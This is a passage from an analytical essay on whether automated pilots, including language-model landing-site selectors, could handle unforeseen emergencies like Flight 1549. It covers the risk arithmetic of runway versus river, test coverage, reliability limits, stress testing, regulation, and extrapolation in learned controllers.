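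Qian and colleagues tested the new system in 72 simulated scenes, and in 61 of them it chose a touchdown point inside the zone that people had marked as safe. The best competing method managed 57, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Another competitor proposed a site in only 63 scenes but was right in 53 of those, the same success rate of about 84 per cent. The new system was better than that one mainly because it always proposed a site. An aircraft without engines needs a landing site, but the people on board would also have to survive the roughly one case in six in which the system chooses wrongly.

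A language model drafted the rules before the tests, and experts inspected the results and asked for changes until they were satisfied. No language model runs during the flight. Since the system can already label water, the experts could allow water landings by editing a rule, without retraining the system. It would then find a particular river by itself, but people would have decided that rivers are acceptable places to land.

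The same division appears in a system that works from satellite images. In *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose in advance which classes of ground their program may propose to a drone. For Nanjing they allowed barren land and a catch-all "background" class, but not water. On the lower-resolution images, the program misclassified dense forest as bare soil because the blurred treetops looked smooth. The researchers now check its output against ordinary maps.

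All of these tests were far easier than finding a place to land an airliner that has lost its engines. A drone needs a few metres of clear ground and can usually hover while its system scans for them. An airliner gliding at 3,000 feet needs a stretch of perhaps a mile or more, and its system would have to assess the surface from miles away at a shallow angle.

### Inferring that water would serve

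A reasoning system might not need a list of approved landing surfaces. In principle, it could start from what a landing has to achieve: the aircraft must stop without breaking up, and the people aboard must then be able to get out. It could then work out that a calm river will do. The machine itself would be improvising, using roughly the reasoning that Sullenberger described afterwards.

In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) built a similar system for a simulated drone with a downward-facing camera. A conventional program finds flat areas in the image and sends up to five of them to a model that interprets both images and text. The model outputs a ranking and the reasons for it. The drone flies to the top-ranked area and descends only if the model approves it on a second check.

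The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which had scored perfectly in their easier trials, by starting the drone from 20 places in a detailed simulated city. The drone landed safely in 15 of the 20 runs, always on an open rooftop. Twice it chose a roof crowded with ventilation equipment, and twice it came down on a highway. In the remaining run, it rejected a clear roof because it mistook some pipes for birds, and then ran out of attempts.

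The closest case to Sullenberger's choice was a run over a sparse area, where the model picked an elevated highway because every alternative was cluttered. Ortiz and colleagues report that it gave the lack of traffic more weight than an explicit instruction to avoid highways. That would be impressive, since choosing a river also means setting aside a good general rule when every other option is worse. However, their published prompts contain no rule about highways, so it is unclear whether the model overrode an instruction.

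GPT-5 was also slow, taking about 26 seconds per answer. Safe landings needed 2.2 rounds on average, with two answers in each round, so the answers alone would take nearly two of the three and a half minutes that Flight 1549 had. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in under four seconds and did nearly as well in the easier trials, but the 20-start test did not include it. Newer models have since replaced both, so these times are a poor guide to what is possible now.

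Hua and colleagues tested the reasoning step on a larger scale. They wrote 200 questions, each with satellite images of four possible landing sites, a list of what stands nearby, and details such as the time of day. A school playground, for example, might be suitable at midnight but not on a weekday morning. The model correctly identified both the best and the worst site in about 68 per cent of cases. Without the information about nearby buildings, it did so in 40 to 44 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing. It made a clear mistake, such as calling the worst site suitable, in about one case in ten. Hua and colleagues report that this falls to 5 per cent without "edge cases", but that excludes 80 of the 200 questions, and edge cases are common in emergencies.

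In an earlier step they asked five models whether individual sites were safe, and the answers showed a trade-off between avoiding unsafe sites and finding safe ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cautious on the Potsdam images. When it approved a site, human annotators agreed 97 per cent of the time, but it rejected almost half of the sites that the annotators considered good. Rejecting a good site is a more serious error for an airliner without thrust, which may have only one, than for a drone that still has charge in its battery.

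These experiments do not show whether a reasoning system would choose a river. Ortiz and colleagues counted any landing on or near water as a failure, and Hua and colleagues filtered out water before the model received any input. A new trial with an airliner over Manhattan would not settle the question either. The vast amount of text that language models learn from must include many accounts of Flight 1549, so a model that suggested the Hudson might be recalling the answer.

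### Weighing the runway against the river

Once a river is on the list, the planner has to compare it with each runway. Let p be the chance of reaching the runway and landing safely, and q the chance that a person aboard survives the ditching. Suppose falling short of the runway kills everyone on board. Then, counting only those aboard, the runway is better when p is greater than q.

The investigators' simulator runs put p at 8/15, or 0.53, for forewarned pilots who turned back at once. The river is then the better choice if a ditching would save more than 53 per cent of the people aboard. But q is very uncertain because airliners rarely ditch, and one lucky landing is not enough to estimate it. The table therefore assumes values for q, and for every p except the first, and shows how many of the 155 people on Flight 1549 would survive on average.

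| Situation | p | q | Survivors, runway | Survivors, river | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarned pilots, good conditions on the river | 0.53 | 0.80 | 83 | 124 | River |
| Computer that turns at once | 0.85 | 0.80 | 132 | 124 | Runway |
| Same computer after a long delay | 0.20 | 0.80 | 31 | 124 | River |
| Forewarned pilots, river at night | 0.53 | 0.40 | 83 | 62 | Runway |

The runway is the better choice if the computer turns at once, and the river is better if it hesitates. So the river could have been the right choice for Sullenberger and the runway the right choice for a machine in his seat. But nobody has measured p for such a machine, and reconstructions like that of Paul and colleagues can't be used to estimate it, because they show only that a path existed.

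The assumption that everyone dies if the aircraft falls short is pessimistic. If a quarter of those aboard would survive a crash short of the runway, then with p at 0.53, trying for the runway saves about 65 per cent of everyone aboard on average. Landing in the river is the better choice only if it would save more than that.

This arithmetic also shows a weakness in NASA's suggestion that a planner should consider waterways only when the airports are exhausted or too risky. If an engineer defined "too risky" as a chance of success below one half, then with p at 0.53 the planner would choose the runway without evaluating the river, although in the first row of the table the river would save 41 more people on average. It would be better to score both and compare them. NASA's method of multiplying the chances along a route would work well for this if somebody could supply a defensible number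 for the water landing.

People on the ground complicate the rule. Let N be the number aboard and G the number of people on the ground who would die if the aircraft fell short. Let w be the weight given to each of those lives relative to one aboard. If a ditching endangers nobody outside the aircraft, the runway is better when:

(1 − p) × (N + wG) < (1 − q) × N

For the computer that turns at once, p is 0.85 and q is 0.80. The right-hand side is 0.20 × 155, or 31 expected deaths. The left-hand side is 23 if deaths on the ground are ignored, which favours the runway. If a crash in Queens would also kill 60 people on the ground, the choice depends entirely on w, the weight given to their lives. Counting them equally raises the left-hand side to 32, which favours the river, while counting them half as much raises it only to 28, which still favours the runway.

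Somebody has to set that number. Meuleau, Plaunt and Smith (2008) wanted NASA's planner to rank its options by a single estimate of risk to the aircraft, its occupants, and people and property on the ground. That requires deciding how much each counts relative to the others, including how much damage to buildings counts relative to loss of life. Kurklu and colleagues describe a version in which danger to the population is one of the factors used to calculate a leg's chance of success. The weight given to that danger is then easy to overlook, because it is part of a number that looks like a forecast about the aircraft.

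A captain makes the same trade-off in a few seconds and without stating a figure, whereas a programmer fixes it in advance for every flight that uses the software. That seems a good reason for regulators, rather than the manufacturer, to set it, and to do so in public. Giving passengers and people on the ground equal weight looks like the natural starting point. It would be hard to defend counting people on the ground for less, even if an airline argued that its first duty is to its passengers, because those on the ground gained nothing from the flight and did not agree to the risk.

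### What a map of surfaces leaves out

The value of q depends on things that a map of surfaces doesn't show. The terrain map that Segal and colleagues used to plan glides around hills gives one height about every 30 metres, with errors of up to 16 metres. That is adequate for avoiding a mountain if the planner adds a safety margin. But the map is useless for spotting a barge, and it could easily miss a bridge or a power line that falls between its points. Engineers can add bridges from other records because bridges don't move.

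Hitting a ferry could kill everyone on the aircraft, but a ferry half a mile away may rescue them before they die of cold. The best stretch of river is therefore clear of boats but close to them. A planner could estimate where boats will be from ferry timetables and the position signals that larger vessels broadcast, though small craft would often be missing. NASA's planner already accounts for fire and medical services at each airport, so adding water rescue would extend an existing idea.

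Ice, waves and darkness also change q. A river that is a good option on a calm afternoon may be a terrible one when it is covered in broken ice, but the stored map would be the same on both days. The planner would need current weather and water temperature, and somebody would have to estimate how much each one affects q.

A live camera can catch some of what the map misses, but this helps only if there is time to act. In the highway run described by Ortiz and colleagues, the road looked empty when the model chose it, but a car drove into the landing area while the drone was on its way. The model detected the car and aborted the landing. This happened again in the same run, and the drone landed on the fifth attempt. A gliding airliner with a barge in its path at 200 feet might be able to swerve, but it can't climb away and make another attempt.

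### Whether anyone could have foreseen the river

A programmer could have anticipated ditching as an option before Flight 1549, since the crew's own checklist included it, although people often cite the flight as something no programmer could have anticipated. Programmers had also anticipated the lack of a runway. Atkins reproduces a flow chart of her planner that her group had published in 2006, three years before the accident, and one branch ends in "Off-field landing required". Her group had not built the part that would handle such a landing.

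Nobody had prepared for a ditching from so low with no thrust, so the crew had to recognize that a procedure written for other circumstances applied to theirs. An automated planner with rivers on its map would not have required that insight, because it could have scored the Hudson as a landing site every second from takeoff, whether or not anything was wrong.

The river is therefore a weak example of an idea only a person could have. It also isn't evidence that a machine can improvise, because in the systems described here people decide beforehand whether water counts as a landing site. A fairer test would present an emergency in which the only usable surface, such as a drained reservoir, appears in no procedure, database or famous accident. It would also include equally unfamiliar surfaces where a landing would be fatal. Researchers could give pilots the same test and time limit.

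## How many situations an automated pilot would have to cover

A trial with a drained reservoir would cover one unfamiliar emergency, but a designer has to plan for all the others too. By a simple count, covering them all looks hopeless. Suppose an engineer describes emergencies with 20 factors, such as height, wind, weight, terrain and the condition of each engine and control surface, and allows five values for each. That gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. If each took one second to simulate, a single computer would need about three million years to run them all.

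The figure depends on how the engineer chose to divide up the possible situations. Allowing ten values per factor instead of five would make it about a million times larger, although the emergencies would be the same. It can therefore be far too high or too low as a measure of what an automated pilot must handle.

### Why the count is too high

A formula can cover a whole range of values. The formula for the height lost in a half-turn, for example, works at 217 knots even if nobody tested that speed. Engineers must check that the formula fits the aircraft, but measurements at a few speeds may be enough. A learned controller without the formula has to learn the relationship from examples, so the number of situations is a more serious problem for it.

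Many combinations also require the same action. Suppose eight of the 20 factors describe damage to the engines and airframe, and this damage affects the landing only through the glide ratio and the steepest safe bank. Replacing the eight factors with these two leaves 14 factors and about 6.1 billion combinations, which a thousand computers could run in 71 days. The assumption would not hold for a fire, because the crew might have to land before it spread.

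Cases near a point where the right action changes deserve the most testing. In the reconstructions of Flight 1549, the aircraft could have reached a runway at one moment but not a few seconds later. Ten tests with a runway at the edge of the aircraft's gliding range would reveal much more than a thousand with the aircraft directly above a long runway.

### Testing pairs and triples

A few conditions occurring together are often enough to trigger a software failure. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared failures in several kinds of software, including medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. In the NASA system, about two thirds of the failures needed only one condition, 93 per cent needed no more than two, and 98 per cent needed no more than three. No failure in any of the systems needed more than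 six.

If that pattern holds, engineers can test every small group of values without testing every full combination. A covering array is a set of test runs in which each pair of values, or each triple, appears at least once. Take three factors with two values each: day or night, calm or gusty, dry or wet. There are eight combinations, but four runs cover every pair:

- day, calm, dry
- day, gusty, wet
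- night, calm, wet
- night, gusty, dry

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. If each factor has five values, 25 runs can cover every pair of values for any two of six factors. These runs form a small array with one column per factor. To cover 20 factors, the engineer places each in its own cell of a six-by-six grid and makes two blocks of 25 runs, for a total of 50. In the first block, each factor takes its values from the array column that matches its grid row. In the second, it uses the array column that matches its grid column. Any two factors are in different rows or different columns, so at least one block covers all their pairs of values.

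Testing larger groups of values takes more runs, but even choosing the runs at random works fairly well. The table shows how many random runs are enough to leave, on average, fewer than one group untested.

| Values tested together | Groups to cover | Random runs | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 210 | 3.5 minutes |
| 3 | 142,500 | 1,500 | 25 minutes |
| 4 | about 3 million | 9,400 | 2.6 hours |
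| 6 | about 606 million | 320,000 | 3.7 days |
| All 20 | about 95 trillion | not needed: run each once | 3 million years |

If six factors are enough to trigger any fault, less than four days of simulation could replace three million years. That is a strong argument against the claim that the number of combinations alone makes the task impossible.

The case for testing only combinations of up to six factors is weaker for a learned controller. Kuhn's team studied programs that people wrote line by line, where a fault is typically triggered by a few explicit conditions, such as jammed flaps together with low fuel. A neural network may combine all its inputs in every calculation, and those studies give no reason to think that six factors are enough to expose its errors. The studies also include only failures that somebody noticed, so they may miss faults that need many rare conditions at once.

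Someone must also decide whether the system's answer in each run was right. That could mean judging 320,000 times whether a river was a better place to land than a runway. A scoring program could do this, but a mistake in the scoring would go unnoticed in every run.

### What the list leaves out

The 95 trillion combinations include only the factors the engineers listed. If they forgot snow, extra runs will never show them that the system cannot recognise a snow-covered runway.

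A list can also contain the right factor with the wrong values. Airbus's checklist assumed that both engines would fail above 20,000 feet. A covering array built on that assumption would have paired the failure with every wind and weight, but never with the low height at which the geese struck Flight 1549.

Timing adds further cases, because the same failures can happen in different orders and at different intervals. Five failures can happen in 120 orders. Sometimes the order makes no difference. But if the flaps jam first, the crew may already have turned towards a long runway when the engines fail, whereas if the engines fail first, the aircraft may be too low to reach one by the time the flaps jam.

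Regulators want developers of learned systems to show that their data leave no such gaps. EASA asks for data that are complete (covering the whole operating domain) and representative (roughly, matching the conditions the system will meet). *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reviews methods for showing completeness. One groups similar driving scenarios to reduce testing, but it ignores interactions between factors. Another divides the domain into small parts and involves arguing that each is covered. The paper found no systematic process that connects such methods to EASA's completeness requirement. In August, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) found that the literature still had no complete process for meeting both requirements. Developers therefore lack an established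 way to show that their data cover even the factors they have listed.

### The limits of proof by experience

A developer could fly the system for a long time and see whether it fails, instead of counting situations. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/T.

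A common target for failures that could destroy an airliner is no more than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through flying alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Ten thousand airliners running identical software, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to accumulate those hours. By the same rule, 500 one-hour demonstration flights without a failure show only that the rate is probably below one per 167 hours.

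In their classic paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical shortcut avoids this limit. They considered a program allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Its first failure would take an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for a first failure would still be 114 years.

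Butler and Finelli then looked at whether engineers could repair each fault as it appeared and project the improvement forwards. This matters for automated flight because developers such as Merlin expect every flight to add useful training data. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 with one fault removed and 0.0008 with six removed. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of those figures and extended it to the target. The engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because the faults left after each repair show up less often.

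Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. But the teams can make similar mistakes, so their versions may fail on the same inputs. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

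A long test can easily miss joint failures. Suppose one version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures happen once in ten million hours instead of the roughly once in three billion that independence would predict. A hundred years of continuous testing would have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers would then be tempted to claim a reliability hundreds of times better than the real one.

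Other specialists mostly disagree about how far software reliability can be quantified. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

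An emergency planner may be one of the easier cases, because it makes far fewer decisions than a flight-control program. Butler and Finelli put the rate for digital flight control at ten or more inputs per second. They calculated that if a program instead received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would shrink from more than a million years to 16 days. They warned that programs that receive inputs less often usually take longer to run, and that someone must check each answer.

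Suppose one kind of emergency happens once in ten million flight hours. To keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion hours, the planner must fail in fewer than one in 100 of these emergencies. About 300 simulated emergencies without a failure would support the claim that it meets this limit, at 95 per cent confidence.

The calculation is sound only if the 300 simulated emergencies resemble the ones that will happen. Accident records give some guidance for familiar failures, but there are no records to sample from for unforeseen emergencies. A planner that can take control must also never do so by mistake during any hour of ordinary flight. Requiring a pilot to approve the plan reduces the risk of a mistaken takeover, but approval takes some seconds.

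### Searching simulations for likely failures

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on flights where nothing goes wrong. One remedy is importance sampling, which makes rare events common in the simulation and then weights the results to correct for it. If an event happens on one flight in 1,000 but on half of the simulated flights, each failure that follows it counts as 0.002 of a failure. Engineers can estimate a small probability this way from far fewer runs.

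Adaptive stress testing searches simulated flights for failures. A program chooses the disturbances in each flight, such as gusts, sensor errors or slow pilot reactions. It scores the flight by adding the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, with a heavy penalty if the flight ends without a failure. Over many attempts, it learns which choices lead to likely failures. For example, one path to a collision might need a single gust with a probability of one in a million, while another needs three ordinary errors with a probability of one in 50 each. The second path has a probability of one in 125,000, so it scores higher, and the engineers should probably fix it first.

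In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), researchers used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners. They searched simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft for the most likely near mid-air collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator was too complicated for the search to control every detail, so the search set the starting numbers for the simulator's random-number generators instead.

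The researchers also compared ACAS X with the older system and reported their findings to the ACAS X developers while the design could still change. Researchers could compare a complex emergency planner with a simple one in the same way, looking for cases where only the complex one crashes.

The method has also worked on software closer to route planning. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used it to search for inconsistencies in the sideways path that a flight management system predicts for an aircraft. The search found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods it was compared with. This is good evidence that a directed search finds faults that ordinary testing misses. It doesn't show how many faults remain, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that stress testing gives no guarantee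 because it may not cover every scenario. The search is also limited to disturbances that the simulator can produce, so it can't find failures caused by birds entering both engines if nobody modelled that event.

### What regulators ask of learned systems

Ordinary flight software faces the same statistical limit, but regulators can approve it without waiting a century because they rely heavily on how people designed it. Engineers write requirements, trace each part of the code back to them, and produce a design that others can read and check. They can't trace a learned model this way because nobody wrote its internal numbers to meet a particular requirement. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA as saying the main challenge is to guarantee that training on samples will "generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data".

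Five years later, EASA's questions were more specific. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends asking what a system is for, where its operating domain ends, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also recommends asking how the operator will detect declining performance or changing data after approval. These are sensible questions, but EASA leaves open how to answer them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that the agency does not specify which tools and processes a developer should use.

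Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is still some way from approving an automated pilot that acts alone. It would class such a pilot as Level 3 AI, meaning that people have little or no part in decisions as they happen. EASA's first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation.

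In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that includes Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Weitering (2024) reports in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that EASA, in its roadmap, expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA's roadmap sets no dates.

The FAA published the first version of its roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, the FAA admitted that the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI. The roadmap sets out principles and priorities for developing one. The Air Current describes its approach as incremental and says it treats AI as a tool, not as a human. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA planned to ask applicants to disclose their use of AI early and to involve itself directly in their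 projects. In June 2026, the US government report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* listed autonomous flight control among the promising uses that nobody yet knew how to certify with confidence.

Industry and regulators are writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to committee slides on SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excluded functions above level C on aviation's scale of software assurance, which runs from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could destroy the aircraft. A learned program that chose a landing place and flew there with nobody able to overrule it would normally belong at level A, so the draft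 offered no way to approve one.

The committee, which received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a report on how reinforcement learning fits it. The limits seem reasonable given how little developers can prove. They also mean that an automated pilot seeking approval soon would need conventional software for its most critical decisions, even if learned parts supplied some of the information.

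### When the emergency is outside the domain

Regulators limit the number of situations mainly by restricting the operating domain. In the earlier example, if the developer seeks approval for only two of the five values of each factor, about a million combinations remain, which one computer could simulate in 12 days. The restriction removes nearly all the combinations but may remove few flights, because most flights take place in ordinary conditions.

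The aircraft then needs a monitor that compares current conditions with the domain. Torens and Gupta (2025) list altitude, light, rain, snow, fog and geographical boundaries among the things a domain can specify. They also describe a requirement to check that conditions match the training data, which is harder because a camera image has no simple limit like a maximum altitude. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) addresses this problem by defining domains through the data a system may receive, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from scenarios.

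Restricting an automated pilot to certain conditions works well when the aircraft can stay within them or has a safe alternative. A system approved only for clear weather can stay on the ground in fog. If fog forms during the flight, it can divert or give control to the crew. A self-driving car that encounters conditions outside its limits can often pull over.

An emergency may take an aircraft outside its automated system's domain when no safe alternative exists. If the developer had approved a system only for flight with working engines, a monitor on Flight 1549 could have detected within seconds that the aircraft was outside that domain, but this would not have helped land it. Without a pilot aboard, another system would have to take over, with a domain of its own. Eventually, one system must keep flying whatever happens, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

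The last system in that chain should therefore depend on as few assumptions as possible. A physics-based planner that measures the actual glide is a better candidate than a controller trained only on healthy aircraft. Regulators could also allow this last system to attempt a landing outside the conditions it was approved for when every alternative is worse. In a World Economic Forum article, Eding Yi asks whether an original permission stays valid when conditions change in flight. It seems that it should for a system of last resort, since withdrawing permission would leave the aircraft uncontrolled.

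### Pilots pass on a small sample too

Examiners cannot test pilots in every situation either. A pilot who handled five simulated emergencies at each of two checks a year for 30 years would face 300, a tiny share of the 95 trillion situations. Even if the pilot handled all 300 perfectly, we could conclude from the 3/T rule only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent per emergency. Nobody has shown by testing that an individual pilot meets a one-in-a-billion standard, so it would be unfair to reject an automated pilot merely because its tests cover only a sample of the possible emergencies.

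Passing a test is weaker evidence of ability for an automated system than for a pilot. An examiner who passes a pilot on handling an engine fire also relies on long experience of how people with similar training behave afterwards, and the pilot has everyday knowledge that the test never covered. A new learned system has no comparable history. It could pass the same test because it has learned the relevant physics or because the scenarios resemble its training examples, and the pass alone does not show which.

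Pilots can share blind spots too. In NASA's simulator experiment, several crews chose the same dangerous runway at Colorado Springs. So Butler and Finelli's warning about separately written programs also applies to two pilots who learned from the same manuals, though it is unclear how much.

Automated systems are much easier to test than pilots, which is a good reason to require more tests of them. A developer can run a system through a million simulated emergencies, far more than anyone could reasonably ask of a pilot. The developer can do this before the system carries any passengers and repeat the tests after every software change.

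A direct comparison needs far fewer emergencies. Suppose crews survive 90 per cent of a set of unfamiliar emergencies and an automated pilot survives 95 per cent. Researchers would need roughly 430 emergencies for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At NASA's pace of 16 runs per crew over two days, this would take 27 crews. They would probably need more, because runs by the same crew are not independent and pilots soon stop being surprised when they expect an emergency on every run.

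## Whether learned systems work beyond their training data

A developer can easily measure how well a learned controller handles cases like those in its training data. The controller's behavior in other cases depends on how it happened to generalize from that data. An unforeseen emergency nearly always involves a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training conditions and the conditions in use.

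### A curve used outside its range

A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose an airliner stalls at 150 knots in level flight. By the rule given earlier, it stalls at 150/√(cos φ) knots at a bank angle of φ. A learned system doesn't have this formula. It has measurements at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, and fits a smooth curve through them, with φ in degrees:

stalling speed = 150 × (1 − 0.000155φ + 0.000088φ²)

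| Bank angle | Fitted curve | True stalling speed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5° | 156.2 knots | 156.1 knots | 0.1 knots |
| 45° | 175.7 knots | 178.4 knots | 2.7 knots |
| 60° | 196.1 knots | 212.1 knots | 16 knots |
| 75° | 222.5 knots | 294.8 knots | 72 knots |

The curve is almost exact between the measurements and still usable at 45 degrees, so extrapolation can sometimes work. At 60 degrees the error is dangerous, because an aircraft flying at 205 knots would already have stalled even though it was nine knots above the stall speed the curve predicts. The output doesn't indicate that the figure for 60 degrees is less reliable than the one for 22.5.

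The error here grows gradually, but error can also appear suddenly. A wing's lift increases almost in proportion to the angle at which it meets the air, until the wing stalls and the lift drops. A line fitted to measurements from below the stall will match them closely but will not predict the drop, even with more measurements from the same range.

Many learned systems also output a confidence figure, which can make matters worse. Suppose a program rates how smooth a patch of ground looks, and every patch in its training photographs scored between 0 and 10. It has learned to separate landable fields from rough ground with this formula, where s is the smoothness score:

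confidence that the patch is a landable field = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(s − 5)))

A patch that scores 7 gets a confidence of 98 per cent. A still lake, which was not in the training photographs, scores 12 and gets 99.9999 per cent. The formula measures how far a patch lies from the boundary between the two kinds of ground in the training data, and a lake lies further from that boundary than any field. Neural networks that sort images usually end with a similar calculation, so they can give wrong answers on unfamiliar input with very high confidence.

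### Almost every new case is extrapolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that learned systems nearly always operate outside their training data. Their definition is strictly geometrical. Each training case is a point in a space with one axis for each measurement, and a skin is stretched tightly around all the points. A new case inside the skin counts as interpolation, because some weighted average of the training cases would reproduce it, and any case outside counts as extrapolation.

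When each flight is described by many measurements, a new flight almost never falls inside the range of the training data, because it is likely to be unusual in at least one of them. As a rough illustration, suppose a flight has a 90 per cent chance of being ordinary in each measurement, independently of the others. The chance that it is ordinary in all of them is 81 per cent with two measurements, 12 per cent with 20, and about 0.003 per cent with 100.

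Balestriero and colleagues rely on a 1988 theorem about points placed uniformly at random inside a ball. When the number of dimensions d is large, a new point will probably fall inside the convex hull of the training points (the smallest convex shape that contains them) only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They compared 100,000 test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a million training pictures, using the 512 numbers a trained network computes to summarise each picture. With ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90 per cent of the test pictures fell inside the skin around the training pictures. With 20 numbers it was 26 per cent, and with 30 only 1 per cent. Yet networks label such pictures very well. They conclude that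 extrapolation in this sense doesn't predict poor performance.

Critics object to the definition. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) points out that real images occupy only a thin, lower-dimensional part of the space of all possible images. A new photograph may therefore be close to familiar ones along that surface but still outside the skin. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by showing that even points on a single curve winding through many dimensions mostly fall outside the skin. The two sides seem to be measuring different things. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* is probably more useful for engineers. It reports that most test images lie well outside the skin, so a network's performance depends partly on how it extends its decision boundaries there.

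Critics cannot dismiss a learned controller merely because an emergency lies outside its training data, since by the strict definition of extrapolation tomorrow's routine approach does too. But a developer cannot use good results on routine approaches as evidence about emergencies. Tomorrow's approach follows the same physics as yesterday's with slightly different numbers, while an aircraft that has lost part of its tail may no longer respond to its controls as it did in the training data. Whether the old relationships still hold matters much more than whether a case falls inside or outside that data.

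When the relationships a controller learned in training no longer hold, engineers hope to cope by having it measure the damaged aircraft in flight, training it on many simulated failures, or giving the problem to a general reasoning model.

### Measuring how the aircraft now responds

An adaptive controller estimates how the aircraft responds to its controls. After each command, it compares the actual response with the one it predicted and corrects the estimate, which it then uses for the next command. The planner that measures the aircraft's glide ratio uses the same idea to choose a path.

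Suppose each degree of aileron (the surface on the wing that rolls the aircraft) normally produces a roll of 2 degrees per second, and damage halves that to 1. The controller's target is a roll of 10 degrees per second. After each cycle, it moves its estimate of the roll rate per degree of aileron halfway towards the measured value.

| Cycle | Estimated roll per degree of aileron | Aileron command | Actual roll, degrees per second |
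|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.0° | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 6.7° | 6.7 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 8.0° | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 8.9° | 8.9 |

The roll is within 2 per cent of the target by the seventh cycle, less than a third of a second at 25 cycles a second. As with the measured glide ratio, the cause of the change does not matter.

The controller's designers do have to foresee the kind of change. If the aileron can move only 8 degrees, no estimate will produce the required roll. If the damage had reversed the response, so that each degree rolled the aircraft 2 degrees per second the wrong way, the estimate would fall from 2 to 0 after one cycle and the next command would require dividing by zero. Engineers can guard against this, but only if they think of it. A gust can also look like a changed response, so a controller that updates its estimate too readily will adjust it in response to gusts.

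L1 adaptive control, one answer to the problem of speed, separates estimation from control. According to *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), this lets the controller estimate as fast as its sensors and computer allow without making the aircraft less stable. Researchers have flown the method on NASA's 5.5-per-cent-scale model of an airliner and on a Learjet, and these real flights are better evidence than most learned controllers have.

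Naira Hovakimyan, a specialist in L1 control at the University of Illinois, joined colleagues there and at Georgia Tech in a project to build an autopilot with what they called the "Sully Factor". *Through NSF grant, researchers creating advanced autopilot to mimic the "Sully Factor"* (Koon, 2019) describes a system that would use cameras, maps and spare sensors to work out what had failed, decide whether to continue the planned flight, and if necessary land somewhere other than an airport. Hovakimyan said that Sullenberger took 32 seconds to understand the failure and choose the river. The cockpit recording suggests that he took longer, so a fast machine could save more time than she claimed. But the article announces a research grant, and it describes the new autopilot's aims rather than any results.

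*Multi-level Adaptation for Automatic Landing with Engine Failure under Turbulent Weather* (Gu and Jafarnejadsani, 2022) describes a related system, also inspired by Flight 1549, that has flown in simulation. It builds on Simplex, a design associated with the Illinois project's leader, Lui Sha. In a Simplex system, a complicated controller does the normal flying, and a monitor switches to a simple, well-checked one when something goes wrong.

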